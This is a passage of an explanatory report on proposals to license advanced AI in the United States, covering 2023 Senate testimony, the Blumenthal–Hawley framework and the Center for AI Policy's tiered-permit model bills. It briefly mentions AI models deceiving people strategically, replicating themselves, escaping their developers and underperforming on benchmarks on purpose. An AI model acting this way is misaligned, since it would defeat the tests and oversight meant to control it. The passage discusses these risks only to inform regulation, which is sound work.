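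Licensing people also achieves little if those without a license can get the models. Bengio pointed out that anyone can cheaply adapt a published model to a new purpose. He therefore wanted governments to stop companies from publishing more large pretrained models, and universities to review risky AI research through ethics boards, as they do in medicine. Bengio said he had been a staunch advocate of open source for his whole scientific career, but he made an exception for the small minority of software that could be dangerous. He repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: if nuclear bombs were software, would anyone allow open-source bombs?

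In July, Blumenthal proposed requiring a license for companies doing "high-risk AI development." Like Bengio's, the license would apply to the developer. Blumenthal combined it with testing and auditing by outside parties or, as he preferred, a new government body. He also suggested requiring companies to report serious failures, as airlines report accidents and incidents to the FAA, and all three witnesses nodded.

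### Required tests for every new model

In his opening statement, Amodei asked for testing and auditing and did not mention licenses. He compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if designed badly or misused. He said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, including tests by third parties and by the government's national security experts. This comes close to premarket approval, since a developer could not release a model that failed.

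American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall later, whereas the maker of an airliner needs the FAA's certificate first. Amodei's plan resembles the law for airplanes because testing comes before release and outsiders do some of it.

Amodei did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the system, as long as it started soon. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. They found that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of the steps in making a biological weapon that people can't learn from Google or textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models could fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, and he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

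Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. He contrasted Anthropic's experts with the graduate students that, as he recalled, another company had used. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but he cared more about being able to replace a test that didn't work, because the science of testing was still immature. He compared regulators to people shortly after the invention of flight, who knew very little about what made planes crash.

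If Congress writes the tests into a statute, they may soon be out of date, but if the agency can change them at any time, a developer may start an expensive training run without knowing what the finished model will have to pass. An AI agency might reduce this uncertainty by agreeing on the tests with the developer in advance, as the FAA does with manufacturers, with an exception for newly discovered dangers. Amodei also wanted a way to recall or modify a model that had passed its tests but later proved unsafe.

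### Predictable like an autopilot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the July hearing that he supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international body. He also thought safe AI needed "analytic predictability," as an airplane's autopilot does. A developer would have to be able to work out from a system's design how it will behave, which is much stronger evidence than good behavior in a sample of situations.

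Large language models could not meet this standard in 2023. Russell said that their internal principles of operation "remain a mystery." If Congress had required predictability at once, none of them could have stayed on the market. Russell seems to have had a later date in mind, since he expected researchers to develop provably safe AI and thought the government could then make it mandatory. He cited nuclear engineering as a precedent. As he recalled, reactor designers originally had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and the standard later rose to once in 10 million years as scientists learned more about reactors.

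Until then, Russell wanted a few firm prohibitions. A system that broke into other computers or copied itself would need a kill switch. The government would recall any system that broke the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, and the company could sell it again only after showing that the system would never repeat the offense. Russell expected this to make companies spend their own money on understanding their systems. He had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, a sum no government agency could match.

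Russell's recall rule might be harder to satisfy than any of the licenses. Marcus had described a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. If one such statement were enough for a recall, probably every chatbot then on sale would have been at risk, and no developer could have proved that the fault would never recur. A workable bill would need to distinguish false statements from help with a weapon, and perhaps tolerate a low rate of false statements.

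### Smith's license for advanced models and high-risk uses

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted two kinds of license, one for advanced models and another for high-risk uses of AI. He called licensing "indispensable" for some high-risk situations but did not think one license or one agency could cover everything. The FDA, for example, would still approve drugs, so it would need to learn how to assess AI.

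Ossoff pressed Smith on whether a company would need the license to train a model, to sell it or to use it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. He imagined a future model called GPT-12 and compared it to a new Boeing aircraft, which the FAA must certify before United Airlines can fly it. OpenAI would need the license before offering the model to Microsoft, but Microsoft apparently would not need another just to put the model into Office. For training, Smith suggested only a form of registration, in which a developer might have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended.

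Smith told Ossoff that the law should cover models, applications and data centers. Microsoft had used much the same division in its May 2023 blueprint for governing AI. An application would count as high-risk if its decisions could affect people's privacy, civil liberties or children, for example. Data centers would have to meet cybersecurity requirements, and any AI controlling something like the electrical grid would need a "safety brake," which Smith compared to the circuit breaker in a house.

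Under Smith's plan, a developer seeking a license for a model would have to show that the model met general safety standards. Software that used the licensed model to help a hospital decide which patients need surgery could then need separate approval for that one use. A regulator would not have to judge every possible use of a general-purpose model at once, but a single product may need two approvals, possibly from different agencies.

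Smith acknowledged that his plan did not solve the problem of small but dangerous models. A model like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, and only a few companies could afford to build one, so a regulator could keep track of them. But a university researcher might build a much smaller open-source model that did four things well, one of which was helping to create a dangerous virus. A compute threshold would miss the smaller model, while requiring a license for every small model would burden many people who posed no danger. As a partial answer, Smith proposed building controls into the data centers where people run open-source models. Microsoft rents out such data centers. The controls would not affect anyone who ran the model on their own machine.

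| Speaker | What would need permission | When | Evidence | Who would judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Projects above a capability threshold | Before deployment, and perhaps before training | Set tests and independent audits | A new agency, with outside auditors |
| Marcus | Products for a mass audience | Before wide release | A safety case showing that benefits outweigh harms | An agency, with outside scientists |
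| Graham and Welch | Building an AI system | Before building, if the nuclear analogy is exact | Independent tests, in Welch's version | A new agency |
| Bengio | People and organizations | Before they work with powerful AI | Evaluations of potential harm, open to audit | National regulators that coordinate with one another |
| Amodei | Each new and more powerful model | Before public release | A set of safety tests | Third parties and government experts |
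| Smith | Advanced models and high-risk uses | Before deployment | Certification against common standards | An independent agency, plus existing ones |

None of these answers included a deadline for the regulator or covered what would happen if it missed one. Smith asked how to keep the government from slowing everything down. He suggested industry standards, national regulation and international coordination, which he said had worked for civil aviation since the 1940s. Agreed standards might well shorten a review, but they don't determine whether a developer may release its model before the review is finished. Blumenthal raised a related problem in May, when he said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise of their own.

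### Objections from IBM, Nvidia and Hirono

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued in May that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies in those areas would have to assess the impact of their systems, test them for bias and attest that they had done so, but they would not need prior approval. Montgomery wanted existing regulators to do most of the enforcement, partly because they could start immediately. She noted that a lender that discriminates is responsible whether a person or an AI tool made the decision.

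Although she generally opposed licensing, she answered "potentially, yes" for some AI tools when Graham asked whether companies should need a license to produce them. She rejected a new agency in the same exchange but later told Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a need for one. She also agreed with Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they would need. That weakens the case for relying on them, though Congress could give them more resources and powers.

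Hirono did not think regulating uses would be enough. A person can ask the same AI tool for a joke or for material to commit election fraud, she said, and it is hard to see how the law would separate the two in advance. Montgomery's approach works best when an organization buys AI for a known purpose, such as judging loan applications, and helps much less when a member of the public misuses a general chatbot.

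But Hirono was also doubtful about licensing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's May record, she could not imagine a scheme able to regulate "the vastness of this game-changing tool." In September she was still asking what it would mean to go beyond "half measures," as the law professor Woodrow Hartzog had urged, when anyone could use AI for almost anything. Her doubt applies most strongly to a license for AI in general. An agency could probably administer a license with Altman's threshold, because it would exempt nearly all developers. But such a narrow license would do little to stop the false information and impersonation Hirono had asked about, because people can produce both with models far below the frontier. Kennedy thought senators were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would more likely take small steps, such as his proposal to make companies disclose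 AI-generated content.

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted licenses for some high-risk uses. He told Ossoff that a model that chooses a medical procedure could kill someone, while one that controls a building's temperature might only waste some power. The Senate Judiciary Committee's September record shows that he was much more doubtful about regulating the creation of models, since developers could train them in any country and even a very large model would fit on a USB drive. He also dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction, whereas Altman had given the power of future AGI as the reason for having a license at all.

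Dally's USB drive example may be an argument for acting earlier. If people can carry a finished model anywhere, a government will struggle to control how they use it, but may have a better chance of controlling its training. Whether it could control training depends on who controls the chips. Dally said no nation or company held a chokepoint, since developers abroad had alternatives to American hardware. Altman thought the chip supply chain gave the United States enough power to set international standards, and Amodei told the July hearing that there were far more bottlenecks in chips and the equipment for making them than in software. All three had a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells the chips that a training license might restrict, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained if foreign competitors had found chips harder to get.

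Russell wanted to build the need for permission into hardware. Computers normally run any program unless security software recognizes it as harmful. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's July record, Russell proposed that computers instead refuse to run a program until they had verified that it was safe. Anyone trying to evade the restriction would have to develop their own hardware, which he estimated would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. When Ossoff asked in September how a government could police portable models, Hartzog worried that trying to track them all would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

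## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" on September 8, 2023, four days before the last of their three hearings that year. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The outline is about 500 words long, with only five sentences on licensing. The senators seem to have left it incomplete on purpose. Blumenthal told the September hearing that they had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the framework to get comments, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

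### Who would register, and who would need a license

The text, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, applies to companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models "used in high-risk situations," such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was already on sale, so the rules would have applied to OpenAI immediately. Altman had told the May hearing that the models of 2023 did not need a license.

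The scope of the high-risk category is unclear because it depends on what customers do. If a company sold software that sorts holiday photos by face, and a police department started using it to identify suspects, the company would apparently have to register, even though the police made the use high-risk. Read literally, the word "companies" would also exclude Smith's example of a university researcher with a small but dangerous model.

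Companies in both categories would have to register with an independent oversight body. The framework's "licensing requirements" include registering information about models and maintaining four programs, but it is unclear whether every registered company would also need a license. The framework does not make it illegal to train or release a model without a license, or give the oversight body the power to refuse or withdraw one. Blumenthal and Hawley presumably intended all of this, since a license that nobody can refuse is little more than registration, but Congress would have to write it into a bill.

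### The four programs

To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The framework does not define these programs, though witnesses and commentators suggested what some might involve.

Risk management is a company's routine for working out what could go wrong with a model and deciding what to do about it. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) suggested drawing on voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. An applicant might submit a list of the risks it has identified, its safeguard against each one, and the names of the people who can stop a release. As an example of a safeguard, Smith told the hearing that software around Microsoft's Bing chatbot flags requests such as how to blow up a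 school, and that the company then intervenes so the chatbot does not answer.

Smith expected pre-deployment testing to involve experts from inside and outside the company. The right tests depend on the model. Dally said Nvidia checks some of its models for bias, such as assuming that a doctor is a man, and checks a biomedical model for unsafe advice. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (Center for AI Policy, 2023) lists capabilities to test for, including writing malware, designing biological weapons, deceiving people strategically and replicating on its own. An applicant might have to show its test plans, its testers' qualifications and results for earlier models.

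Data governance means rules for what data a company collects, how it stores the data and who may use it. At the September hearing, Dally said Nvidia had trained an image generator on Getty Images pictures under an agreement that pays the photographers. Hawley said Microsoft had released a database of 10 million faces in 2016 without the consent of the people shown, and that China had used it to train facial recognition software. Smith said he was not familiar with that use. A developer might have to document where its training data came from and whether it had permission to use it. A regulator worried about weapons might also ask whether the developer had removed from the data any material on making viruses more contagious.

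Incident reporting begins once the model is in use. Elsewhere in the framework, the senators proposed a public database of significant incidents for consumers and researchers. An applicant might show that its staff collect complaints, investigate the serious ones and report them to the oversight body. A bill would have to define a reportable incident fairly narrowly, because a chatbot with millions of users constantly makes small mistakes.

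### A careful company with a dangerous model

As written, the framework lets a company qualify for a license by maintaining these programs. It does not require anyone to find a particular model safe before the company releases it. The FDA, by contrast, can reject an excellent company's drug because the drug does more harm than good.

An airline's operating certificate is a closer match to the framework's license. The FAA grants it to a company with suitable manuals, trained staff and maintenance programs, and the airline does not then need approval for each flight. But the FAA has also approved the design of every airliner in the fleet by issuing a type certificate, and the framework has no equivalent of that.

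Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary developer from earlier, maintains all four programs. Its testers find that a new model can give a beginner usable instructions for making a dangerous virus, and that the model's safeguards block 99 of every 100 such requests. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The staff record the finding, the managers decide the risk is acceptable, and Tamarack releases the model.

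On a literal reading, Tamarack has met every condition. It identified the risk, ran the tests, followed its data rules and has no incident to report yet. The oversight body might reply that a company that releases such a model is not really managing its risks. That is a reasonable reading of "risk management," but the body would then have to decide how much risk is too much, and the framework contains no standard for that. Smith came closer to one in his written testimony, where he wanted licensing to ensure that highly capable models meet "defined safety and security objectives." If Congress set such objectives and the body checked every model against them, the license would become a form of premarket approval.

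The framework also makes AI companies liable for harms, both through enforcement by the oversight body and through lawsuits, so the body could act against Tamarack after someone used the model to cause harm. Acting after the harm may be adequate when a chatbot leaks personal data, but it is a poor response to a pandemic.

Conversely, a company with no data governance program would not qualify for a license, even if nobody could name any harm its general-purpose model might do.

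Licensing a company's procedures still has good reasons behind it. New models would not each have to wait for a separate license, and the license could apply before training, because an official can inspect procedures before a model exists. It also relies less on the science of testing, which Amodei had called immature in July.

Hartzog, the law professor, told the September hearing that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary, but that companies use them to turn the law into "managerial box-checking exercises." He did praise the senators for combining several tools. Hawley gave Hartzog's concern some support by pointing out that Microsoft's safety architecture had not prevented the "Sydney" episode. Smith replied that the company had not envisioned that kind of use.

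People who welcomed the framework disagreed about what it would license. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote about licensing firms, while the Center for AI Policy wrote about licensing models. Smith's written testimony referred to licensing developers, but at the hearing he compared the license to the FAA's certification of a new Boeing aircraft. He also hoped that a system "evaluated as safe" in one country could qualify as safe in another, which would require evaluating the system itself. Smith probably took the framework to require more than its text does.

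### What the framework leaves out

The framework has no numerical threshold. It gives GPT-4 only as an example of a sophisticated model, so the developer of a somewhat weaker model could not tell whether it had to register. The Center for AI Policy wanted a bill to set specific criteria, which the oversight body would adjust over time. It also wanted the criteria to account for better algorithms, and pointed to Anthropic's use of "effective compute," which counts algorithmic improvements as extra computing power. If new methods make training twice as efficient, a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as 10<sup>26</sup>. This would keep a compute threshold closer to what models can do, but someone would have to measure the efficiency gain, and developers would have a reason to understate it.

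The Center for AI Policy also proposed a "fast-track" exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or autonomous transportation. Its priorities differed from those of Blumenthal and Hawley, who might well have considered self-driving cars a high-risk use because they can kill people. The center was mainly concerned with catastrophes, and it endorsed licensing general-purpose models without discussing facial recognition.

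The lack of a safety standard is a more serious problem, because what happens to Tamarack's model depends on that standard. CSET argued that the government needs to define safety, responsibility and harm before it can license firms properly. It suggested starting with its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harms that AI systems have caused. Such a catalog would help with common problems like biased hiring software, but much less with a danger that has never materialized.

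The Center for AI Policy wanted the oversight body to examine the developer's technical safeguards, including how well they work and where they fail. The body would also review information security, meaning which parts of a model the developer plans to share, with whom, and how it keeps everyone else out. Finally, it would study the model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is. These additions would bring the license much closer to approval of a model, since officials would examine the model itself. But the Center asked the body to "consider," "evaluate" and "understand" these matters, and did not specify what result would justify a refusal. An official who had all this information about Tamarack's model would still have no rule for deciding whether blocking 99 requests in 100 is good enough.

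The framework also sets no review period, and neither CSET nor the Center for AI Policy suggested one. A slow review would do less harm if the license covered companies, because an established developer could keep releasing models in the meantime.

The framework also has no rule for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In his testimony, Smith listed the effect on open-source models among the details that needed more thought. The four programs suit these models badly. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can see how people misuse it, but one that has published its weights may learn of an incident only from news reports, if at all. The framework's export controls might restrict open-weight models more than the license would. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted these controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Publishing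 weights online makes them available in those countries too, so a strict version of the rule could amount to a ban on publishing them. The senators were aware of the issue, because they had written to Meta after one of its models leaked online.

Companies would also want to know how to appeal a refusal, which the framework does not cover. Licensing might lead to a good deal of litigation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law could leave model licensing open to legal challenge, and concludes that the Constitution significantly limits how the government can govern AI.

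### Audits, state enforcement and conflicts of interest

The oversight body would have the authority to audit "companies seeking licenses." Read literally, this phrase covers applicants but not companies that already have a license, though a company's procedures are at least as likely to get worse after it gets one. A bill would probably cover both. Audits would be optional, so their number would depend on the body's budget. The regulator would do the audits itself, rather than the independent experts Altman had wanted.

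The senators were more tentative about state enforcement, asking Congress only to consider giving state attorneys general "concurrent" authority, which would let them enforce the federal rules without waiting for the oversight body. Both senators were former state attorneys general. Blumenthal told the September hearing that the Federal Election Commission had often been "a lot less than fully effective," and state enforcement would offer some protection if an AI regulator had the same weakness. But states could interpret the rules in conflicting ways, especially a term as loose as "risk management."

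The body's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to guard against regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between the agency and the companies it oversees. Such rules might stop officials from owning shares in AI companies, or make them wait before taking a job at one. Stricter rules would make it harder to hire people who have built frontier models, since most of them work for the companies that need licenses. The body was also supposed to monitor technological developments, and Smith's suggestion that it might do this best "in partnership with licensees" would have made it harder for the body to stay independent.

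### The other four parts

The rest of the framework deals with liability, national security, transparency and consumer protection. Besides allowing people to sue AI companies, the senators wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. The national security part would extend the export restrictions to chips and related equipment. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark or otherwise label deepfakes. When a company used AI to make an important decision about someone, that person could ask for a human review. The senators called the notice and review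 requirements "safety brakes," though Smith used the term for emergency shut-offs. The framework would also strictly limit generative AI for children.

### Reception and what became of it

Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step," and the Center for AI Policy urged Congress to pass it into law. Opponents objected to licensing itself. Techdirt's *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* mocked the framework as "an awful lot of government control, state power, and licenses." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute accused the senators of escalating a "war on computation" in a September 13 essay. The Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video Debating Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which lists the essay, calls the approaches then under consideration "highly repressive." That description fits a strict version of the framework, in which the oversight body could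 block each new model, but is harder to apply to a license that a company could keep by maintaining four programs.

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but no bill with the framework's licensing text appears to have followed. The subcommittee was still gathering evidence a year later, with its sixth AI hearing of that Congress scheduled for September 17, 2024, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. That month, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as proposed but not enacted. In 2025 the two senators introduced S. 2938, a bill for a federal program to assess AI systems. In a September 2026 letter quoted by Solender, they told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

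## The Center for AI Policy's model bills and their tiered permits

The Center for AI Policy, which had urged Congress to pass the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, also wrote its own complete licensing legislation. It published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024 and a revised version, the Responsible AI Act, in 2025. Both are model bills, which advocacy groups draft in the hope that a legislator will introduce them. The 2024 bill would have required a developer to get up to four permits for each highly capable model. The 2025 bill relies more on private auditors, whose findings a government office would review before issuing a deployment permit.

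The Center for AI Policy posted its first model bill in March 2024. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the bill to part of a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI, though the Center did not endorse every suggestion in that plan. The Center formally announced the bill that April in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to fully address the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz then went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. He liked much of it but thought several parts went too far.

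### Four tiers of concern

The 2024 bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Apparently nothing |
| Medium concern | Final training run of at least 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, if no higher tier applies | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
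| High concern | Any capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier; a score of 80% on any listed benchmark also moves a medium-concern model here | Get permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would set deployment requirements within 30 months |

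The compute figures are only starting values, which the agency could change. The line between the first two tiers is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one hundredth of the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. By their estimate, a training run of that size would need roughly $1 million of compute, so a start-up or a well-funded university could have crossed the line. Mowshowitz thought it should have been higher, although a developer in the second tier would have faced only registration and testing, and could have started training without permission.

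To register, the developer would tell the agency who is training the model, where, for what purpose, and the maximum amount of compute they would use. The developer would also report the model's final scores on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of what a model can do. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for test scores before training begins. The drafters may have wanted a forecast, since permit applicants would get credit for having predicted their models' capabilities well.

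Once training starts, the developer would test the model every month. If it scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to report the result and stop training, because the model would now be high-concern and need a permit.

The 2024 bill would use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing and a capability threshold to decide which need a permit. This seems better than using only one threshold.

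But the tier system depends heavily on the benchmarks. A high score on a general exam may have little to do with the ability to design a pathogen. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose, which the bill would treat as a misdemeanor and Mowshowitz thought should be a felony. And as better models become cheaper to build, more developers will reach any fixed score, so an 80% cutoff that covered three companies in one year might cover thirty a few years later. The agency would have to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by September 1 each year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted the agency to also consider whether each threshold was still necessary, because otherwise the thresholds might only get stricter.

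The top tier comes close to a ban. In setting its requirements, the agency would consider whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether the developer has mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned (roughly, that it reliably does what people intend), and whether the system is inherently unable to copy itself or help make weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought the answers would nearly always be no, except perhaps if researchers found a new kind of architecture or proof. He accepted that some systems should be off limits for now, but objected that the bill lets the agency decide where to draw the line, and that it could draw it much too high or much too low.

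### Four permits for one model

A high-concern model would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, the weights and the deployment, and the agency would judge each one on different evidence.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would consider |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of hardware | Checks on who the customers are, cybersecurity, and protection against physical theft |
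| Training | One system, with the features listed in the application | The maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how capabilities will develop, a plan for halting if the theory is wrong, a compute budget and schedule, and safeguards against the model's escape |
| Weights | Possession of one set of weights | How dangerous the weights are, protection against theft, and limits on who gets access |
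| Deployment | One final version, for a stated set of users | Evidence that the system is robustly aligned, plans for tracing, monitoring and shutting it down, and its potential for catastrophic misuse, self-replication or speeding up AI development |

The permit for weights has no obvious counterpart at the FDA or the FAA. It would cover the period between training and release, when theft and internal use are already risks. The training permit resembles the construction permit for a nuclear reactor, because an official has to judge something that does not exist yet. To address this, the bill would require the developer to predict what the model will be able to do and explain how the developer will respond if the prediction is wrong. An unexpected jump in ability would then be a reason to stop, even if nobody had shown that the new ability was dangerous.

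A developer would have to apply again if it substantially changed its hardware, model or user base, or wanted to add features not listed in its training permit. Mowshowitz could not tell what counted as a feature. He asked Google's Gemini chatbot to interpret the clause, and it guessed that even a new button for clearing the chat history might require a permit, whereas making the model faster would not. Speed probably matters more for safety than such a button, since a faster model can do more in a given time. A company's lawyers could plausibly have the same worry about the clause, though a chatbot's guess is poor evidence of how a court would read it.

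A grandfather clause would exempt existing systems. Developers of specialized systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. The agency would charge application fees but exempt research, fast-track and open-source applicants. The bill does not specify the fee amounts.

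The fast track depends on what the developer says the system is for. Mowshowitz thought it should depend on what the system can do, because a powerful general model remains powerful even if its developer calls it a recommendation engine. Jules Robins, who also read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, pointed out that the same problem can arise when the developer is honest. A system trained for a narrow task, such as forecasting supply and demand, might do it best by learning a great deal about the whole world.

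### Scores, judges and appeals

The applicant would have the burden of proof, since the activity would stay illegal until the agency approved it. But the bill sets no fixed safety standard. The agency would write scoring rules for each kind of permit, decide what it takes to pass, and update the rules at least once a year. The bill lists precautions the agency could require, such as outside audits, attempts by hired experts to break into the developer's systems, limits on compute, watermarks and liability insurance, and the agency would have to explain why it left any out.

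Some points would depend on the applicant as well as the model. The agency would consider the developer's plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz saw a reason to judge the applicant, because a company determined to get around the rules can satisfy almost any checklist. But he thought this discretion would also let officials lock out newcomers or deny a permit to someone the administration disliked, giving Elon Musk as an example. He would have preferred more firm requirements and fewer scores, so that a developer could know what approval required before spending heavily.

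Open-weight models would score especially poorly. By Mowshowitz's count, a developer that publishes its weights would get no points on five of the eight original deployment factors. It could not trace users, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent risky modifications or shut the model down, and anyone could remove the model's alignment by further training. If the agency weighted the factors equally, a perfect score on the other three would give the model less than 40% of the available points. Yet the bill also requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open-source development fairly and to make no automatic decisions. Mowshowitz thought these requirements were incompatible with the scoring factors, and that anyone who took the risks seriously would prohibit open weights for high-concern models.

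Three human "AI Judges" would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. The agency would pick the judges at random from those its administrator had appointed. They would have 60 days to approve or refuse the application, attach conditions or request revisions. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet this deadline, and Mowshowitz found this a little too relaxed. He does not describe any automatic approval, so the developer would presumably have to wait if the judges were late.

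Choosing judges at random makes decisions harder to rig but also less consistent. Suppose 40% of the judges would refuse a certain application and a panel of three decides by majority. The chance that at least two of the three would refuse it is 3 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> × 0.6 + 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 35%. If the developer could resubmit the application to a new panel, its chance of at least one approval in two tries would rise from 65% to about 88%. The agency would therefore need a rule on resubmissions. Mowshowitz raised this problem but didn't find an easy answer.

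A refused applicant could go to an appeal board, which could reconsider the application from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz objected that criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, whereas with dangerous models the worse mistake is to approve one. He would set a somewhat lower standard and let the developer try only once. Robins approved of the bill's check in the other direction, which would give a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

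The 2024 bill is more specific about conflicts of interest than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. To attract experts despite these limits, the agency would be allowed to hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base pay for many positions. Mowshowitz worried about people moving between the agency and the industry but feared that the limits were too harsh.

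### Hardware, liability and emergencies

The agency would also track high-performance AI chips to help it find unregistered training runs. Robins cited Google research suggesting that developers might be able to train a frontier model on scattered computers without a large stock of specialized hardware. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a danger but expected such training to remain inefficient for some time.

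The bill would make developers strictly liable for harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful, with an exception for honest error. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but suspected that this combination was too aggressive.

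It would be a felony, with a sentence of 10 to 25 years, to train a model after the agency refused a permit, or to knowingly violate a permit's conditions or defy an emergency order. But using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this gives a developer who expects a refusal a reason not to apply.

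The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier AI work. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but thought that a President who believed an AI system posed an imminent threat would act anyway, and that it would be better to have a law governing how the President could do so.

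### Objections to the drafting

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Mowshowitz replied that Cato objects in these terms to almost everything, which may be true but does not answer the legal argument. Mark and Scher later found that the Constitution significantly limits model licensing, which suggests that Duffield's objection had at least some merit.

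Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian technology bill he had ever read. His most specific complaint was about the agency's power to make rules. Congress normally gets 60 days to review a major new rule before it takes effect. The agency could skip this wait if it decided that delay would increase a major security risk, though Congress could still overturn the rule afterward. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement was reasonable.

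Mowshowitz also agreed with Chilson about the bill's clause on rules that Congress rejects. An agency normally can't reissue such a rule in substantially the same form. Under the bill, changing one important threshold or consequence by 20% would be enough to make it a different rule. If Congress struck down a rule covering models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the agency could issue another covering models above 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. He called this "shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed.

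The bill would also make stricter rules hard to challenge in court. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring rule, a judge could set the change aside only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* called this a one-way ratchet, since the agency could tighten its rules almost freely but would have to make formal findings before loosening them. The drafters seem to have wanted uncertainty to count in favor of caution, as it does in drug law when a developer has not shown that its drug is safe. But the bill would apply that principle to the rules themselves, rather than to one product at a time as drug law does.

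The same reader counted at least 50 provisions that had never appeared in federal legislation, and thought it unwise to try them all at once because, if the system failed, nobody would know which provision was to blame. The count is an estimate, but the objection is a good one, and anyone borrowing from the bill might first enact a few of its parts separately.

Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, mocked the clause on what courts should do if they find part of the law unconstitutional. Courts ordinarily strike out the invalid part and keep the rest, but under the bill they would instead amend that part to reduce major security risks as far as the Constitution allows. Mittelsteadt read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz defended the clause because it still limits courts to what the Constitution permits, though he was not sure that they could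 lawfully rewrite a statute this way.

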